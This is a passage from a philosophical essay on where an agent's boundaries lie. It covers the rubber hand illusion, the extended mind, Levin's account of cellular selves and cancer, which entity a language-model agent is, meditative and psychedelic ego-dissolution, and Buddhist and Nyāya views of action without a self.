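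Longer training also changes the brain's structure. *Secondary somatosensory cortex of primates* reports that grey matter increased by up to 17% at the most affected points in three adult macaques learning to use a rake. The earliest changes appeared after a week of intensive training, and growth generally peaked when the monkeys stopped improving. This growth is evidence of learning, but it doesn't show what the new tissue represents.

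Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept that the brain's maps of the body can change, including with tool use, but argue that this rarely, if ever, means that a brain area has acquired a new function. More often, they argue, experience strengthens inputs and abilities that were already there. Applied to the macaques, this would mean that the neurons still related what the monkey saw to what its hand was doing, but over a larger region. That is compatible with a flexible body model, though the flexibility would be less dramatic than phrases like "the rake became part of the arm" suggest.

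Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen described the rubber hand illusion in *Rubber hands 'feel' touch that eyes see* (1998). Ten participants each sat with their left arm hidden behind a screen and a life-sized rubber left hand in view. For ten minutes, the experimenters stroked the rubber hand and the hidden hand with small brushes, synchronising the strokes as closely as they could. Participants tended to feel the touch where they saw the brush, and eight of the ten, without prompting, described the rubber hand as if it were their own. In a second experiment, participants closed their eyes and slid their right index finger along under the table until it seemed level with the left one. After the illusion, they judged their left hand to be closer to the rubber hand than it was, and those who reported a longer illusion made larger errors.

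The participants neither controlled the rubber hand nor maintained it, so only the third boundary had moved. They knew the hand was not their own, but how it felt to them changed, as did their judgement of where their real hand was. In *The Rubber Hand Illusion*, Marieke Rohde, Massimiliano Di Luca and Marc Ernst (2011) found that the judged position of the hidden hand could drift towards the rubber hand when participants only looked at it, whereas the feeling of ownership required synchronous stroking. A shift in where someone locates her hand is therefore poor evidence on its own that she feels the rubber hand is hers.

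Andreas Kalckert and Henrik Ehrsson (2012), in *Moving a Rubber Hand that Feels Like Your Own*, let participants control the model hand in the rubber hand illusion. Its finger could move together with the participant's own. When the experimenter moved both fingers, participants still felt that the hand was theirs but not that they were moving it. When the model hand pointed the wrong way, they could feel in control of it but felt less strongly that it was theirs. A person can thus feel in control of something without feeling that it is part of her, and the reverse.

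### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that the mind can extend beyond the body. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes useful information. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed this before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role in guiding his actions as Inga's memory plays in guiding hers.

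Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because it is constantly with him and easy to consult, he trusts it automatically, and he wrote the entries because he accepted them at the time. Their argument therefore doesn't make every library part of its readers' minds. They also suggest that Otto himself, and not just his memory, is best regarded as a combination of an organism and its external resources.

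Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that this confuses being connected to a process with being part of it. A thermometer on the wall may guide what you wear every morning without becoming part of your mind. Supporters of the extended mind can answer that the same objection would apply to Inga's hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, which is also connected to the rest of her brain, and ask why the skull should matter. One possible reason is that Inga's cells maintain her hippocampus, while nothing in Otto's body maintains his notebook. But that difference concerns the boundary of his living body, and Clark and Chalmers were asking which things guide his behaviour in the way beliefs do. The simulated creatures raise the same issue, because moving a memory unit to the other side of the boundary changes whether an action comes "from within".

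Jakob Hohwy draws the boundary of the mind much further in, where sensory receptors deliver their signals and where predictions about movement leave, mainly in the spinal cord. He argues that these form a Markov blanket around the brain. This would exclude most of Otto's body as well as his notebook. Clark replies in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that living things have many nested blankets, which can change over a lifetime, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. He keeps the boundary between agent and world but rejects the assumption that there is a single, fixed one. He also accepts that the boundary we emphasize depends partly on what we want to explain.

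Clark uses an experiment on facial expression to argue that Hohwy's boundary is too narrow. Havas and colleagues used Botox to stiffen people's faces, then timed them reading sentences, such as one about a close friend going into hospital. The Botox slowed their reading of emotional sentences. In a follow-up, a gel that increased feedback from the face had the opposite effect. These results suggest that understanding such sentences normally involves a loop through the face. But a stiff keyboard also slows a writer down, so the results don't settle whether the face is part of the mind or only a cause of what happens in it, which is what Clark and his opponents disagree about.

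### How far a cell's self reaches

Tools and notebooks extend an agent that already exists, but the biologist Michael Levin asks how an agent forms from smaller ones. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), he proposes that a self reaches as far in space and time as the events it can measure, model and try to affect. A tick senses and acts only in its immediate surroundings, with little memory or anticipation. A dog remembers a good deal but can't care about what will happen in the next town two weeks from now. People plan decades ahead and may worry about the eventual death of the sun. Levin uses "goal" to mean a state that a feedback system works towards, and he makes almost no claims about consciousness.

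An animal's cells can work towards goals far larger than a cell. If experimenters move a tadpole's facial organs out of place, the eyes and jaws travel along unusual paths until they form a largely normal frog face. A tail grafted onto a salamander's flank slowly turns into a limb. Groups of cells can also decide together. When experimenters disrupt the signals that set left and right in an embryo, all the cells in a region pick the same side at random, instead of each cell picking separately.

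Levin explains cancer as a shrinking of this reach. Neighbouring healthy cells exchange electrical and chemical signals through small channels called gap junctions. If these close, a cell can no longer detect what happens further away and starts to treat the rest of the body as its environment. It multiplies and moves to wherever conditions are best for it. Its reach in time shrinks as well. Healthy cells help to maintain a body that may last a century, while a tumour may kill its host, and itself, within a year. On this account, a cancer cell is no more selfish than a healthy one, because each works for itself but the healthy cell's self is larger.

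The main experiments changed the voltage across cell membranes. When researchers reduced this voltage in a particular population of cells in genetically normal tadpoles, pigment cells began to behave like a spreading melanoma. In each tadpole, either all the pigment cells changed or none did. In other experiments, researchers introduced human genes that normally cause tumours and prevented the tumours by increasing the voltage. Levin's *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* adds that salamanders and flatworms are highly resistant to cancer, although their ability to regenerate depends on plentiful cells that can divide. One might expect these animals to be especially prone to cancer if it were caused only by damaged genes in dividing cells.

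This is good evidence that cancer-like behaviour can occur without genetic damage, that genetic damage doesn't always cause a tumour, and that communication between cells matters. It is weaker evidence that selves shrink. A biologist could accept all of it and say only that voltage affects how cells divide and migrate. Levin would reply that a metaphor is justified if it leads to new experiments, and he hopes doctors could treat some tumours by reconnecting the cells rather than killing them. But doctors could try that treatment without any view about selves. His later *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* presents the role of gap junctions in expanding and contracting a self as a hypothesis.

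The proposal is also ambiguous. The region that an agent measures and tries to affect is usually much larger than the agent, which Levin places at its centre. For example, a person can worry about the sun without the sun being part of her. Levin's account of cancer relies on a narrower idea, the structure that a cell works to maintain. A healthy liver cell helps to maintain a liver, while a cancerous one maintains little beyond its own surface. In cancer, then, the second of the three boundaries moves inwards for the cell, but it may hardly move for the body, because the body continues to supply the tumour with blood.

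### Language-model agents

Programs built on large language models, which generate text piece by piece, have no skin or membrane to suggest where the agent ends. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) asks which thing a user is addressing. One candidate is the weights, the numbers fixed by training, but the same weights serve a vast number of conversations at once. A running instance, which applies the weights to one conversation, is closer to what the user seems to be addressing, although it needn't stay on one machine. Jonathan Birch (2025), in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto*, notes that data centres in different cities may process successive steps of a single conversation. A third candidate is the persona, the character that the text presents, which can reappear in many conversations and might survive a change of weights. Chalmers leans towards something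 identified by the conversation rather than the hardware. The three boundaries don't single out one candidate here. The running instance produces the outputs, engineers maintain the system, and if the system represents anything as itself, it may well be the persona.

### Vague, moving and overlapping boundaries

One way a boundary can be unclear is by being vague, which means there are borderline cases that no further information would settle. When you breathe in a garden, an oxygen molecule passes through your lungs into your blood, and there is probably no exact moment at which it becomes part of you. But it was clearly outside you before you breathed it in, and this kind of vagueness gives no reason to doubt that there is a difference between you and the garden.

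An agent's boundary can move and still be clear at every moment. The range of things a macaque controls expands when it picks up a rake and shrinks when it drops the rake, and we can say where the boundary is if we specify the time. Disagreements about whether the rake is part of the animal may just come from leaving out the time.

Boundaries overlap when two systems share some of their parts. According to Levin, a swarm, its animals, and their organs and cells can each have their own goals, so one cell may belong to several selves at once. Boundaries can overlap even when each is sharp and fixed, just as a street can lie entirely within both a parish and a police district. We may therefore be unable to say where the agent ends until we specify which agent we mean. Overlap also means that something can be good for one agent and bad for another that contains it. A growing tumour cell may be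 doing well by its own standard while the body is dying.

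## Acting and experiencing when the sense of self is lost

The rubber hand illusion changes what a person feels is part of her. Some meditators and drug users report a much larger change, in which they lose the felt boundary between self and world, or the whole sense of being someone. They are still agents by the standard a protocell meets. Their reports might show whether a person can also choose, speak and follow instructions without feeling like anyone, but researchers have mostly asked these people what they felt and have seldom tested what they could do.

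### Dissolving the boundary on request

Nave, Trautwein and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Boundary Dissolution in Meditation*, studied 46 meditators with between 115 and almost 25,000 hours of lifetime practice. A Buddhist teacher first trained them for three weeks to dissolve their sense of their boundaries, using whatever technique suited them. Each participant then lay still in a dark room while a scanner recorded the brain's magnetic fields. Following spoken instructions, the participant spent a minute either maintaining a clear sense of her boundaries or letting it dissolve.

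The interviews that followed lasted 33 minutes on average. The interviewer asked participants to pick one moment when they had heard the instruction and describe what came next, leaving out their beliefs about meditation. Two raters independently coded every interview for six features. One was mood, which most participants described as pleasant during dissolution, though four felt strong fear. The table gives the other five features. Some participants described more than one level of a feature, and the raters counted them at each level.

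| Feature | Least changed | Most changed | Participants at the most changed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency | Actively controls attention | Does nothing | 15 |
| Self-location | Inside the body | No definite place | 12 |
| First-person perspective | An observer distinct from what she observes | No such division | 7 |
| Attention | Focused and moving | Formless | 9 |
| Body sensations | Clear | Imperceptible | 18 |

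These five features tended to change together. A participant whose body sensations had faded, for example, had usually also lost track of where she was. In a statistical analysis, a single dimension of depth accounted for 58% of the variation in all six features. Depth was largely unrelated to mood. The participants who went deepest were typically those who relaxed, gave up effort and stopped directing their attention. The researchers call this "letting go", though one of these participants remarked that it took effort.

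The link between passivity and depth is partly built into the measure. Nave and colleagues calculated depth by adding up the scores for the five features in the table, including the sense of agency, so being passive automatically raised a participant's depth score. Better evidence for the link is that agency also correlated with self-location, which the raters scored separately (the correlation was 0.50, where 1 would be perfect). But letting go may not cause the other changes, since people with more hours of practice tended to report both less agency and deeper dissolution. The review *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators* describes these correlations with practice as only weak to moderate.

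Training may also have shaped what the participants said. The researchers had also planned to code the sense of ownership but dropped it, partly because participants described it in Buddhist jargon. According to *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Neurophenomenology*, an earlier group of Buddhist-trained meditators could dissolve the sense of self more reliably than the sense of time or space, as one would expect if people get better at the experiences their tradition emphasizes.

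The participants heard each instruction, changed state, changed back a minute later and afterwards rated their success, with an average of 2.3 out of 3 for dissolution. Something in them was evidently keeping track of the task, even in those who said there was no observer. But the instructions came at the beginning and end of each minute, so the instruction to end the state may itself have interrupted it. One participant said there was "no experience at all" during the deepest stretch, which sounds like a gap in consciousness rather than an experience without a self.

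### What the brain recordings add

The recordings are some evidence that the participants were doing different things in the two conditions. In *Suspending the Embodied Self in Meditation Attenuates Beta Oscillations*, Trautwein, Schweitzer and colleagues analysed data from the same 46 people. During dissolution, rhythmic brain activity in the beta band weakened, most strongly at about 27 cycles per second. The weakening at the back of the brain's midline came mainly from people who described radical changes, including a suspended sense of agency. The changes in beta activity matched the interviews better than they matched the quick self-ratings, which supports interviewing people at length.

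Röhr, Atad and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Self*, asked whether a computer could tell from the recording alone which state a person was in. They had complete data for 41 of the participants, with five minutes each of dissolution, maintained boundaries and ordinary rest. Their most successful measure was complexity, which counts the distinct patterns in a signal, so static scores higher than a steady hum. A program trained on part of one person's data could distinguish dissolution from rest in about 64% of that person's remaining snippets, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to about 57% when the researchers trained the program on some people and tested it on others.

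So brain activity differs between the two states, but not by enough to tell reliably whether somebody has lost their sense of self. The difference may also have other causes, since dissolving one's boundaries involves widening one's attention and relaxing, and either could change brain activity even when the sense of self is intact.

Dor-Ziderman, Ataria and colleagues (2016), in *Self-specific processing in the meditating brain*, had asked whether the processes that separate self from world are all-or-nothing or come in degrees. The interviews suggest that they come in degrees, at least in what people feel. Half of the 46 meditators reported no change in their first-person perspective, although many of them had felt their bodily boundaries soften.

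### What drugs take away

People who have never meditated can give similar reports within minutes of taking certain drugs. *Looking for the Self* (Millière, 2017) identifies three classes of drug that have this effect, although they act on different brain receptors: classical psychedelics such as LSD and psilocybin, dissociative anaesthetics such as ketamine, and drugs such as salvinorin A that activate the kappa opioid receptor. The effect depends on the dose. In pooled data from eight psilocybin experiments, 22% of participants given the highest dose passed the threshold for a strong experience of boundlessness.

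Much of this evidence comes from questionnaires, which are imprecise. In one survey, 691 people rated statements such as "I lost all sense of ego" for their experiences with psychedelics, cocaine and alcohol. People tended to answer the eight statements about ego dissolution alike, and scores were much higher for psychedelics than for the other two drugs. But Millière points out that similar answers are unsurprising, because several of the statements mean nearly the same thing, and that none of them defines "self" or "ego".

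People's own descriptions are more informative. Day and Zahavi (2026), in *Psychedelic ego-dissolution*, analysed 411 reports by users of 5-MeO-DMT, a psychedelic that can take effect within seconds. Nearly all the reports came from the website Erowid, and 223 described some disruption of the sense of self.

| Change the user described | Share of the 411 reports |
|---|---|
| Losing one's place in space or time | 15.6% |
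| Losing ownership of the body or control of it | 9.5% |
| Losing thoughts about oneself, including one's identity | 5.6% |
| Losing ownership of one's thoughts or control of them | 2.2% |
| A stronger or wider sense of self | 12.9% |
| Extreme loss, with hardly anything left | 16.8% |

These figures are probably low, since nobody asked the users about each item and people don't mention everything that happened to them. Still, they support Millière's view that a person can lose some forms of self-consciousness and keep others. One user no longer felt she had a body but kept her thinking, and felt "made entirely of thought". Another lost ownership of his thinking and was flooded by negative thoughts that weren't really "my thoughts". Nobody could say which user had lost more of the self, just as nobody could say whether a deaf person or a blind person has lost more of perception.

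That is why Millière and colleagues treat self-consciousness as having several dimensions. Drugs and meditation may affect a person's memories and plans differently from her sense of being in a body. The single dimension found in the meditators need not conflict with this, because things that vary together in one group can still be separate, as height and weight are. The meditators had all taken the same course and were all lying still in the dark, which would make their experiences more alike. Even among them, once Nave and colleagues allowed for the other features, location was linked to body sensations and agency to attention, which suggests there may be two routes into the same state.

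### Is any experience nobody's?

Even if each form of self-consciousness can be lost, Dan Zahavi denies that they can all be lost at once and leave an experience that belongs to no one. He holds that the subject of any experience is aware of it in a way that nobody else is. I may learn of your headache from your face, but you are aware of it by having it. Philosophers call this "for-me-ness". It needn't involve a thought about oneself or a feeling of being in a body.

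Since this is a claim about all experience, one clear exception would refute it. The philosopher Chris Letheby thinks 5-MeO-DMT provides one. His favourite example is the journalist Michael Pollan, who wrote that under the drug his "I" was blown to confetti while he remained conscious and terrified. Pollan reported the thought that this might be death, "though there was no longer a thinker to have it". Letheby accepts that nearly all human experiences have for-me-ness, but argues that this one didn't. Millière used this and similar reports to argue that all six forms of self-consciousness he distinguishes can be absent at once.

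Memory poses a problem for such examples, because it is unclear how Pollan could remember the episode as something that happened to him if he didn't experience it as his at the time. But the episode took place in his brain and left traces there, and those traces may be enough for him to remember it. Somebody who finds a photograph on her own phone can conclude that she took it, although she isn't in the picture. Similarly, Pollan's sense that the episode happened to him may arise only when he recalls it.

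This answers the objection, but it also makes the reports less reliable. If remembering can add a self that was absent, it might also leave out one that was present. Day and Zahavi quote a user who remembered losing his ego only "as a pale fact, not a reality".

Day and Zahavi give several reasons not to take the reports literally. Only one user, Pollan, explained what he meant by "ego", and he meant the part of him that pursues status, food and sex and insists on being in control. Someone could lose that part and keep for-me-ness. Many users also said they couldn't put the experience into words. And users often felt terror or bliss, which is hard to understand unless what happened mattered to someone. Day and Zahavi conclude that the 69 reports of extreme loss describe self-consciousness reduced to almost nothing. The user is still aware of being there but has no idea who she is, like someone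 who wakes with total amnesia in a dark room and can't move.

The point about the word "ego" is good, and it shows that Pollan's sentence doesn't settle the matter by itself. The argument from terror is less convincing, because it doesn't show that the terror felt as if it *belonged* to somebody. It shows only that somebody was terrified, which Letheby can accept, since he doesn't deny that there was a man on the drug. The 69 reports don't confirm the alternative interpretation either, since Day and Zahavi picked them out as possible cases of total loss and then gave them a different name.

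They think the nature of consciousness implies that all experience has for-me-ness, so no report could count against their view, and they consider it a mistake to look for exceptions. Readers who accept this argument will reinterpret whatever Pollan says, and nothing in the 411 reports will change the minds of those who reject it.

Some of the dispute has turned out to be about words. According to Day and Zahavi, Millière accepted in 2025 that every conscious state has for-me-ness, but he prefers not to call this a form of self-consciousness. If so, he and Zahavi could agree about what Pollan went through and disagree only about whether to call it selfless. Letheby disagrees about more than words. He says that Pollan is better placed than anyone else to report the experience, but that this is a fact about who has access to it, not about how it felt. Day and Zahavi reply that a person's authority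 about her own headache depends on how the headache is given to her. That may be true of headaches but not of every experience a brain can have.

### Deane's reconciliation

The reports also challenge theories in which experience depends on self-modelling. Those theories are false if a person can lose her self-model entirely and remain conscious. Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, tries to defend one of them by distinguishing what the drug removes from what it leaves intact.

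Deane, working within the free energy framework, proposes that an organism constantly estimates how reliably its actions bring about the conditions it needs, and that experience depends on this estimate. The organism experiences the results as feelings. For example, a pianist who progresses more slowly than she expected on a difficult piece feels frustrated, which pushes her towards something she can manage. The same kind of estimate, applied to her movements and thoughts, gives her the sense that she produces them.

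His explanation of ego dissolution runs as follows:

1. The brain normally predicts the effects of its own actions and plays down the sensations that match, much as the electric fish subtracts its own pulses.
2. Psychedelics weaken the brain's general expectations, so sensory signals count for more and far more of them seem surprising.
3. The effects of the person's actions, including mental actions such as directing her attention, then seem unpredictable.
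4. Since the brain treats surprising events as coming from outside, it stops representing the person as a cause of what is happening, and her sense of self goes.
5. The estimate of how well things are going continues, so the experience still feels wonderful or terrible.

Deane thinks this remaining evaluation is the core of self-modelling, so the reports don't contradict his theory. He concedes that if self-consciousness means awareness of oneself *as oneself*, the drug state may well have none, but his theory was never that experience requires self-consciousness in that sense.

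The concession barely weakens his position, and it shows how a self-model could go at one level and persist at another. Some of the details fit badly, however. Deane follows a distinction on which complete dissolution is blissful and incomplete dissolution is frightening, but Pollan was terrified throughout, and he described about as complete a loss of self as anyone has. Millière attributes the difference in mood to other factors, such as personality, previous experience and whether the person resists.

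Meditators pose a further difficulty because some of them report much the same loss of self while sitting quietly in a dark room, without many surprising sensations. Deane describes focused meditation as increasing a person's control over her own feelings. If he is right about both cases, the sense of self can fade when control seems to fail and also when someone who has control stops exercising it.

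### Doing things without feeling like the one who does them

None of these reports shows that a person has stopped being an agent. The sense of agency is an experience, and a person can lose it and still act. The clearest cases come from depersonalization disorder rather than meditation. People with the disorder feel detached from their bodies and thoughts, often as if they were robots or onlookers, and this can last for months or years. Many of them still go to work, cook and hold conversations. Deane explains the condition as a general estimate that one's actions make no difference, but that estimate is wrong, because these people's actions make as much difference as anyone's.

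A 5-MeO-DMT report quoted by Day and Zahavi describes something similar in a more extreme state. The user could not tell where he ended and the sober companion watching over him began, and when he wrote about it he put a question mark after some uses of "I" and "my". He still tried to tell her that he was uneasy. He wasn't sure he had managed it, but he probably had, because she reassured him. He reached out and pulled her towards him only later, when the world began to come back. Speaking to someone for comfort is an action by most standards, and he seems to have done it with a badly damaged sense of self. He hadn't lost that sense altogether, though, since he wanted to get a grip on himself.

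Other reports suggest the opposite. One person in a survey that Deane cites said that sensory input "was not translated into needs, feelings, or acting by ‘me’". If people in the deepest states mostly lie still, we have hardly any examples of people acting in those states.

The passive meditators are also a poor example of people who act without feeling that they do. They had stopped steering their attention and were not moving, so they had very little to feel in control of. Their reduced sense of agency may therefore have been accurate.

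Nave and colleagues suggest that the basic sense of self comes from moving, sensing and making an effort to attend. If so, acting would tend to bring the sense of self back, and researchers might never observe one without the other. Even that would not make the sense of self necessary for acting, since it could be a by-product, like the heat from a running engine.

Losing the sense of self doesn't show that the self-model is gone, either. Metzinger's phenomenal self-model is only the conscious part of the self-model, and the rest can guide behaviour without being felt. When the man on 5-MeO-DMT spoke, his brain had to coordinate his breath, tongue and lips, and it presumably used information about where they were, even if he had no idea whose mouth it was.

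### Absorbed skill

Most people have experienced a milder loss of the sense of self while absorbed in an activity. A pianist in the middle of a familiar piece may have no thoughts about herself, and she often plays better as a result. In *Flow* (1990), the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi described loss of self-consciousness as a typical part of such absorption.

Experiments partly support this. Sian Beilock and her colleagues found that experienced golfers putted more accurately while listening for a particular tone than while attending to their own swing. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had a chess master add up numbers read aloud to him, about one a second, while playing at five seconds a move. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master. Hubert Dreyfus took such cases to show that experts respond directly to the situation, without deliberating or thinking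 about themselves.

Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, disagrees. She argues in *Thought in Action* (2016) that experts often do think about what they are doing, especially when something is difficult or when they want to improve. Beilock's own results are compatible with this view. Novice footballers dribbled better when they attended to their feet, and so did experienced players using their weaker foot.

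Absorbed skill is good evidence that people can do complicated, purposeful things without thinking of themselves as themselves, but it doesn't show more than that. The pianist still hears the music from where she sits and feels her fingers on the keys. Csikszentmihalyi also reported that people in flow feel in control, which the passive meditators did not. The pianist's playing depends on very precise predictions of her own movements, so she probably relies on her self-model more than usual.

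### What would decide it

The most important case would be a person who acts in a clearly goal-directed way while lacking *every* form of self-consciousness. Suppose a participant in deep dissolution can stop an unpleasant noise by pressing one of two buttons, and the experimenter swaps which button works halfway through. A participant who is pressing in order to stop the noise will switch buttons, while one acting from habit will keep pressing the old one. An interview afterwards would establish what, if anything, the participant felt herself to be.

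The same experiment could test part of her self-model. The brain's early response to a sound is usually weaker when the person has produced the sound herself, because the brain predicts it. Nave and colleagues gave their meditators a simple task of this kind after the main session, to see whether dissolution changes the effect. If each button press also made a click, the possible results would be these:

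| Does she switch buttons? | Does her brain dampen the clicks? | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | She can pursue a goal without a sense of self, while a self-model still operates |
| Yes | No | She can do so without this part of her self-model either |
| No | Yes | Choice may need a sense of self, or she may no longer mind the noise |
| No | No | Little, since the drug or meditation may have impaired her in many ways |

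The main difficulty is knowing whether her sense of self stayed dissolved while she was pressing. Her memory of it may be poor, and a program that is right 64% of the time can't reliably show whether she was in that state at any particular moment. Being asked to choose might also bring back the effort she had to give up to reach that state. People who say they have had a lasting loss of the sense of self, and who walk and talk in that condition, would therefore make better subjects than people lying still in a scanner.

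## Buddhist and Advaita accounts of action without an individual self

Some people who report a lasting loss of the sense of self describe it in the language of Buddhism or of Advaita ("non-dual") Vedānta, a school of Hindu philosophy. Both traditions teach that there was never an individual self to lose. This is a claim about what exists, so it applies equally to people who feel like a self, and the meditation studies can't settle it. The traditions disagree about what follows for action. Many Buddhist philosophers hold that actions happen but no self performs them. The Advaita philosopher Śaṅkara, who probably lived in the eighth century, believed in exactly one self, identical with all that is real, and argued that it never acts.

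### Deeds without a doer

The best-known Buddhist statement on action without a self comes from *The Path of Purification* by Buddhaghosa, a fifth-century monk: "There is no doer of the deed, or one who experiences the result." He says there are only things that "roll on". According to the website Dharma Records, Buddhaghosa was quoting older teachers, who aimed these verses at Indian philosophers outside Buddhism. In *‘No Doer of a Deed’*, the Buddhist teacher Titmuss objects that the Buddha never said this, and that if deeds had no doer, nobody would be responsible for them.

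Buddhists divide a person into five groups of elements, called aggregates: the body, feelings, perceptions, volitions and consciousness. The Buddha argued that none of them is a self, because a self would have control over itself, and nobody can simply choose what body or will to have. In a chapter of Repetti's *Buddhist Perspectives on Free Will*, Martin Adam uses a regress to make the point about the will. I may want to be rid of a desire, but that wish is another desire, and eventually I reach one that I just find in myself.

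If a person is only these elements, the word "person" needs explaining. In the dialogue *Milindapañha*, the monk Nāgasena asks a king whether the king's chariot is its axle, its wheels or its frame, or something apart from them. The king answers no each time and concludes that "chariot" is a label for such parts when they are together. "Nāgasena" is a label of the same kind. *Buddhaghosa on seeing things as they are (1)* (Indian Philosophy Blog, 2018) explains that, on this view, one can speak of oneself by convention, though ultimately there is no person to find. In a passage translated on theravada.su, Buddhaghosa likewise calls "a being" a "mere term of common usage" for the aggregates.

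Interpreters disagree about how much of the person the chariot dialogue denies. The philosopher Mark Siderits reads it as reductionism, the view that a person is nothing more than the elements. Titlin (2021), in *Discussion on the Self in "Milindapañha" on Chariot*, reads it as emergentism, on which a whole can be something new that its parts produce together. If Titlin is right, a person might be a doer, just as a chariot carries the king although no wheel can do so alone. The reductionist answers that the wheels, axle and frame carry him together, and that the chariot is not a further thing helping them.

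Vasubandhu, who wrote in the fourth or fifth century, applied similar reasoning to action. Suppose a woman remembers how good last week's mango was. On his account, the recollection gives rise to interest, interest to consideration, consideration to effort, and effort to a "vital energy" that moves her hand. He then asks, "So, what does the self do here?" Chadha and Nichols, who quote the passage in *Self-Control without a Self*, read him as arguing that the self is superfluous. This removes one of the main reasons for believing in selves, though it doesn't prove that they don't exist.

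Denying that there is an owner behind the processes doesn't remove agents in the minimal sense, since a bacterium has no such owner either. The conflict is over boundaries. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a cell is one thing whether or not anybody thinks so, while Siderits's Buddhist reductionist denies this of every composite object. The reductionist argues that a building can't be identical with its atoms, since it is one and they are many. It can't be a separate thing either, since it would then have to be present wherever its atoms are, either wholly or in part. It is too large to be wholly present where each atom is, and if only part of it is there, we have to ask how the building relates to those parts. The reductionist concludes that the mind treats many things as one because this is useful, and that this is also true of a bacterium.

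### How every part can have a controller

Buddhists tell people to master their anger, which seems to require someone to do the mastering. The eighth-century monk Śāntideva raised this objection to his own view, asking "who is it that resists what?" A person can disapprove of anything about herself, including her temper, her tastes and her habit of self-criticism, and she can try to change it. If nothing can act on itself, as a knife can't cut itself, then changing these things seems to require a self separate from all of them.

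Siderits answers in *Buddhism as Philosophy* (2007) that control passes among shifting coalitions of mental and physical elements. For example, a woman who has quarrelled with a colleague might spend three days like this:

| Day | What she tries to change | Which elements do the changing |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Her anger at him | Her wish for calm and her memory of an earlier quarrel |
| Tuesday | Her wish for calm, which now looks like cowardice | Her sense of fairness and what remains of the anger |
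| Wednesday | Her sense of fairness, which now looks touchy | Her affection for him and her wish for calm |

No element in the table acts on itself. Each element she tries to change can be changed by another, but no single element does all the changing. The objection assumes that if everything has a controller, then one thing must control everything, which doesn't follow. If a group of friends cut one another's hair, everyone has a barber, but no one friend has to cut everyone's hair.

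This defeats the argument, though it doesn't show that human minds work this way. The psychologist Roy Baumeister argues instead that the self is an executive with a limited supply of willpower. In his experiments, people who had just done one task requiring self-control, such as suppressing their reactions to a film, did worse on a second. Chadha and Nichols reply that other researchers have had trouble replicating this. They also cite studies by Veronika Job and colleagues, in which only people who *believed* that willpower runs out showed the effect. In a later study, Indian participants, who tended to think that exerting willpower is energizing, did better on the second task. Since a belief about willpower is itself a mental state, these results can be explained without an executive.

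Chadha and Nichols propose a "horizontal" account instead, in which desires compete and the strongest wins. They borrow Alex Watson's comparison with a race, which has a winner without a referee deciding who may cross the finishing line. This account explains decisions easily, but it makes self-control hard to distinguish from its absence, because the strongest desire also wins when a monk breaks his vow of celibacy. They therefore add that an episode counts as self-control only if the winning desire fits Buddhist values. They accept that a Stoic who resists temptation out of piety towards a god then shows no self-control. But that seems to confuse controlling oneself with being good, since a burglar who keeps still for an hour despite a cramp is controlling himself very well.

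Like Dennett's termites, Siderits's coalitions have no centre, but they need information about what they control. The woman's wish for calm can affect her anger only if something registers that she is angry. Siderits's account therefore does without a central self but still relies on the kind of state that a self-model contains.

### Persons without selves

Siderits answers the worry about responsibility by distinguishing two ways for a statement to be true. A statement is ultimately true if it matches how things are independently of anyone's concepts. It is conventionally true if it belongs to a useful way of talking that treats certain collections as single things. He compares conventional truth to the truth of "Hamlet is a Danish prince", which is true in the story although no such man existed. Suppose Kim shoots Lee. It is ultimately true that one brief event caused another, in a chain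 that stretches back to before Kim's birth. It is also conventionally true that Kim killed Lee and deserves blame.

Siderits thinks people go wrong when they mix talk of persons with talk of the events that make them up. They look among the events inside Kim for something that could be to blame, find only events with earlier causes, and conclude that Kim isn't responsible. To block this inference, Siderits proposes that no statement may refer both to a whole and to the ultimate elements. This rule makes "This building is made of such-and-such atoms" meaningless, along with "Kim is a series of mental events", although a Buddhist seems to need the second sentence to explain the label "Kim". Siderits grants that no classical Indian Buddhist held the full position, and that it justifies blame by the good effects of blaming, which is not how most people think of desert.

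Chadha and Nichols prefer not to rely on conventional persons, because on the usual view such persons are fictions and so cause nothing.

Jay Garfield's distinction between selves and persons meets this difficulty better. In *Losing Ourselves* (2022), he describes the self as something supposed to stand behind the body and mind, owning both and remaining the same while they change. As evidence that people believe in such a thing, he asks us to imagine wanting the sprinter Usain Bolt's body for a short time. The wish is that *I* should have Bolt's body, which makes sense only if I think of myself as distinct from the body I have now. We can imagine exchanging minds in the same way. Garfield denies that such a self exists.

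A person, in contrast, is a human being in a web of relations with others, who can make promises and owe money. Persons exist partly because of social practices, as banknotes do. A banknote is real money, although nothing in the paper itself makes it so. Garfield draws on the Madhyamaka school, which holds that nothing exists independently, so momentary mental events are no more real than persons. On his view, Kim is the doer and need not be called a fiction, so Buddhaghosa's verse would be correct about selves but misleading about people.

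### One who saw and now wants

Philosophers of the Hindu Nyāya school argued that action is evidence of a lasting self. Suppose a man sees a mango and wants to taste it. Seeing doesn't reveal sweetness, so he must be relying on an earlier taste. But if I have tasted mangoes, that doesn't make you want one. According to the argument in *The Buddhist Philosophy of Universal Flux*, whoever sees the colour now must therefore be the one who once enjoyed the taste. An old comparison likens the self to one spectator looking out through two windows, sight and taste.

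Recognition makes the argument harder to dismiss. A person who thinks "I am touching what I saw" is comparing a present perception with a past one, and neither perception alone could account for the comparison. According to *Tattva Sangraha Vol 1*, Uddyotakara, a sixth-century Nyāya philosopher, compared this with several men watching a dancing girl. The men can connect their separate perceptions because they all concern her glances. Similarly, he argued, a person can connect her own perceptions because she recalls each as "cognised by me", so they must have some single thing in common. The example shows only that separate perceptions need a common factor. That factor needn't be an observer, and watching the same dancer doesn't make the men one observer.

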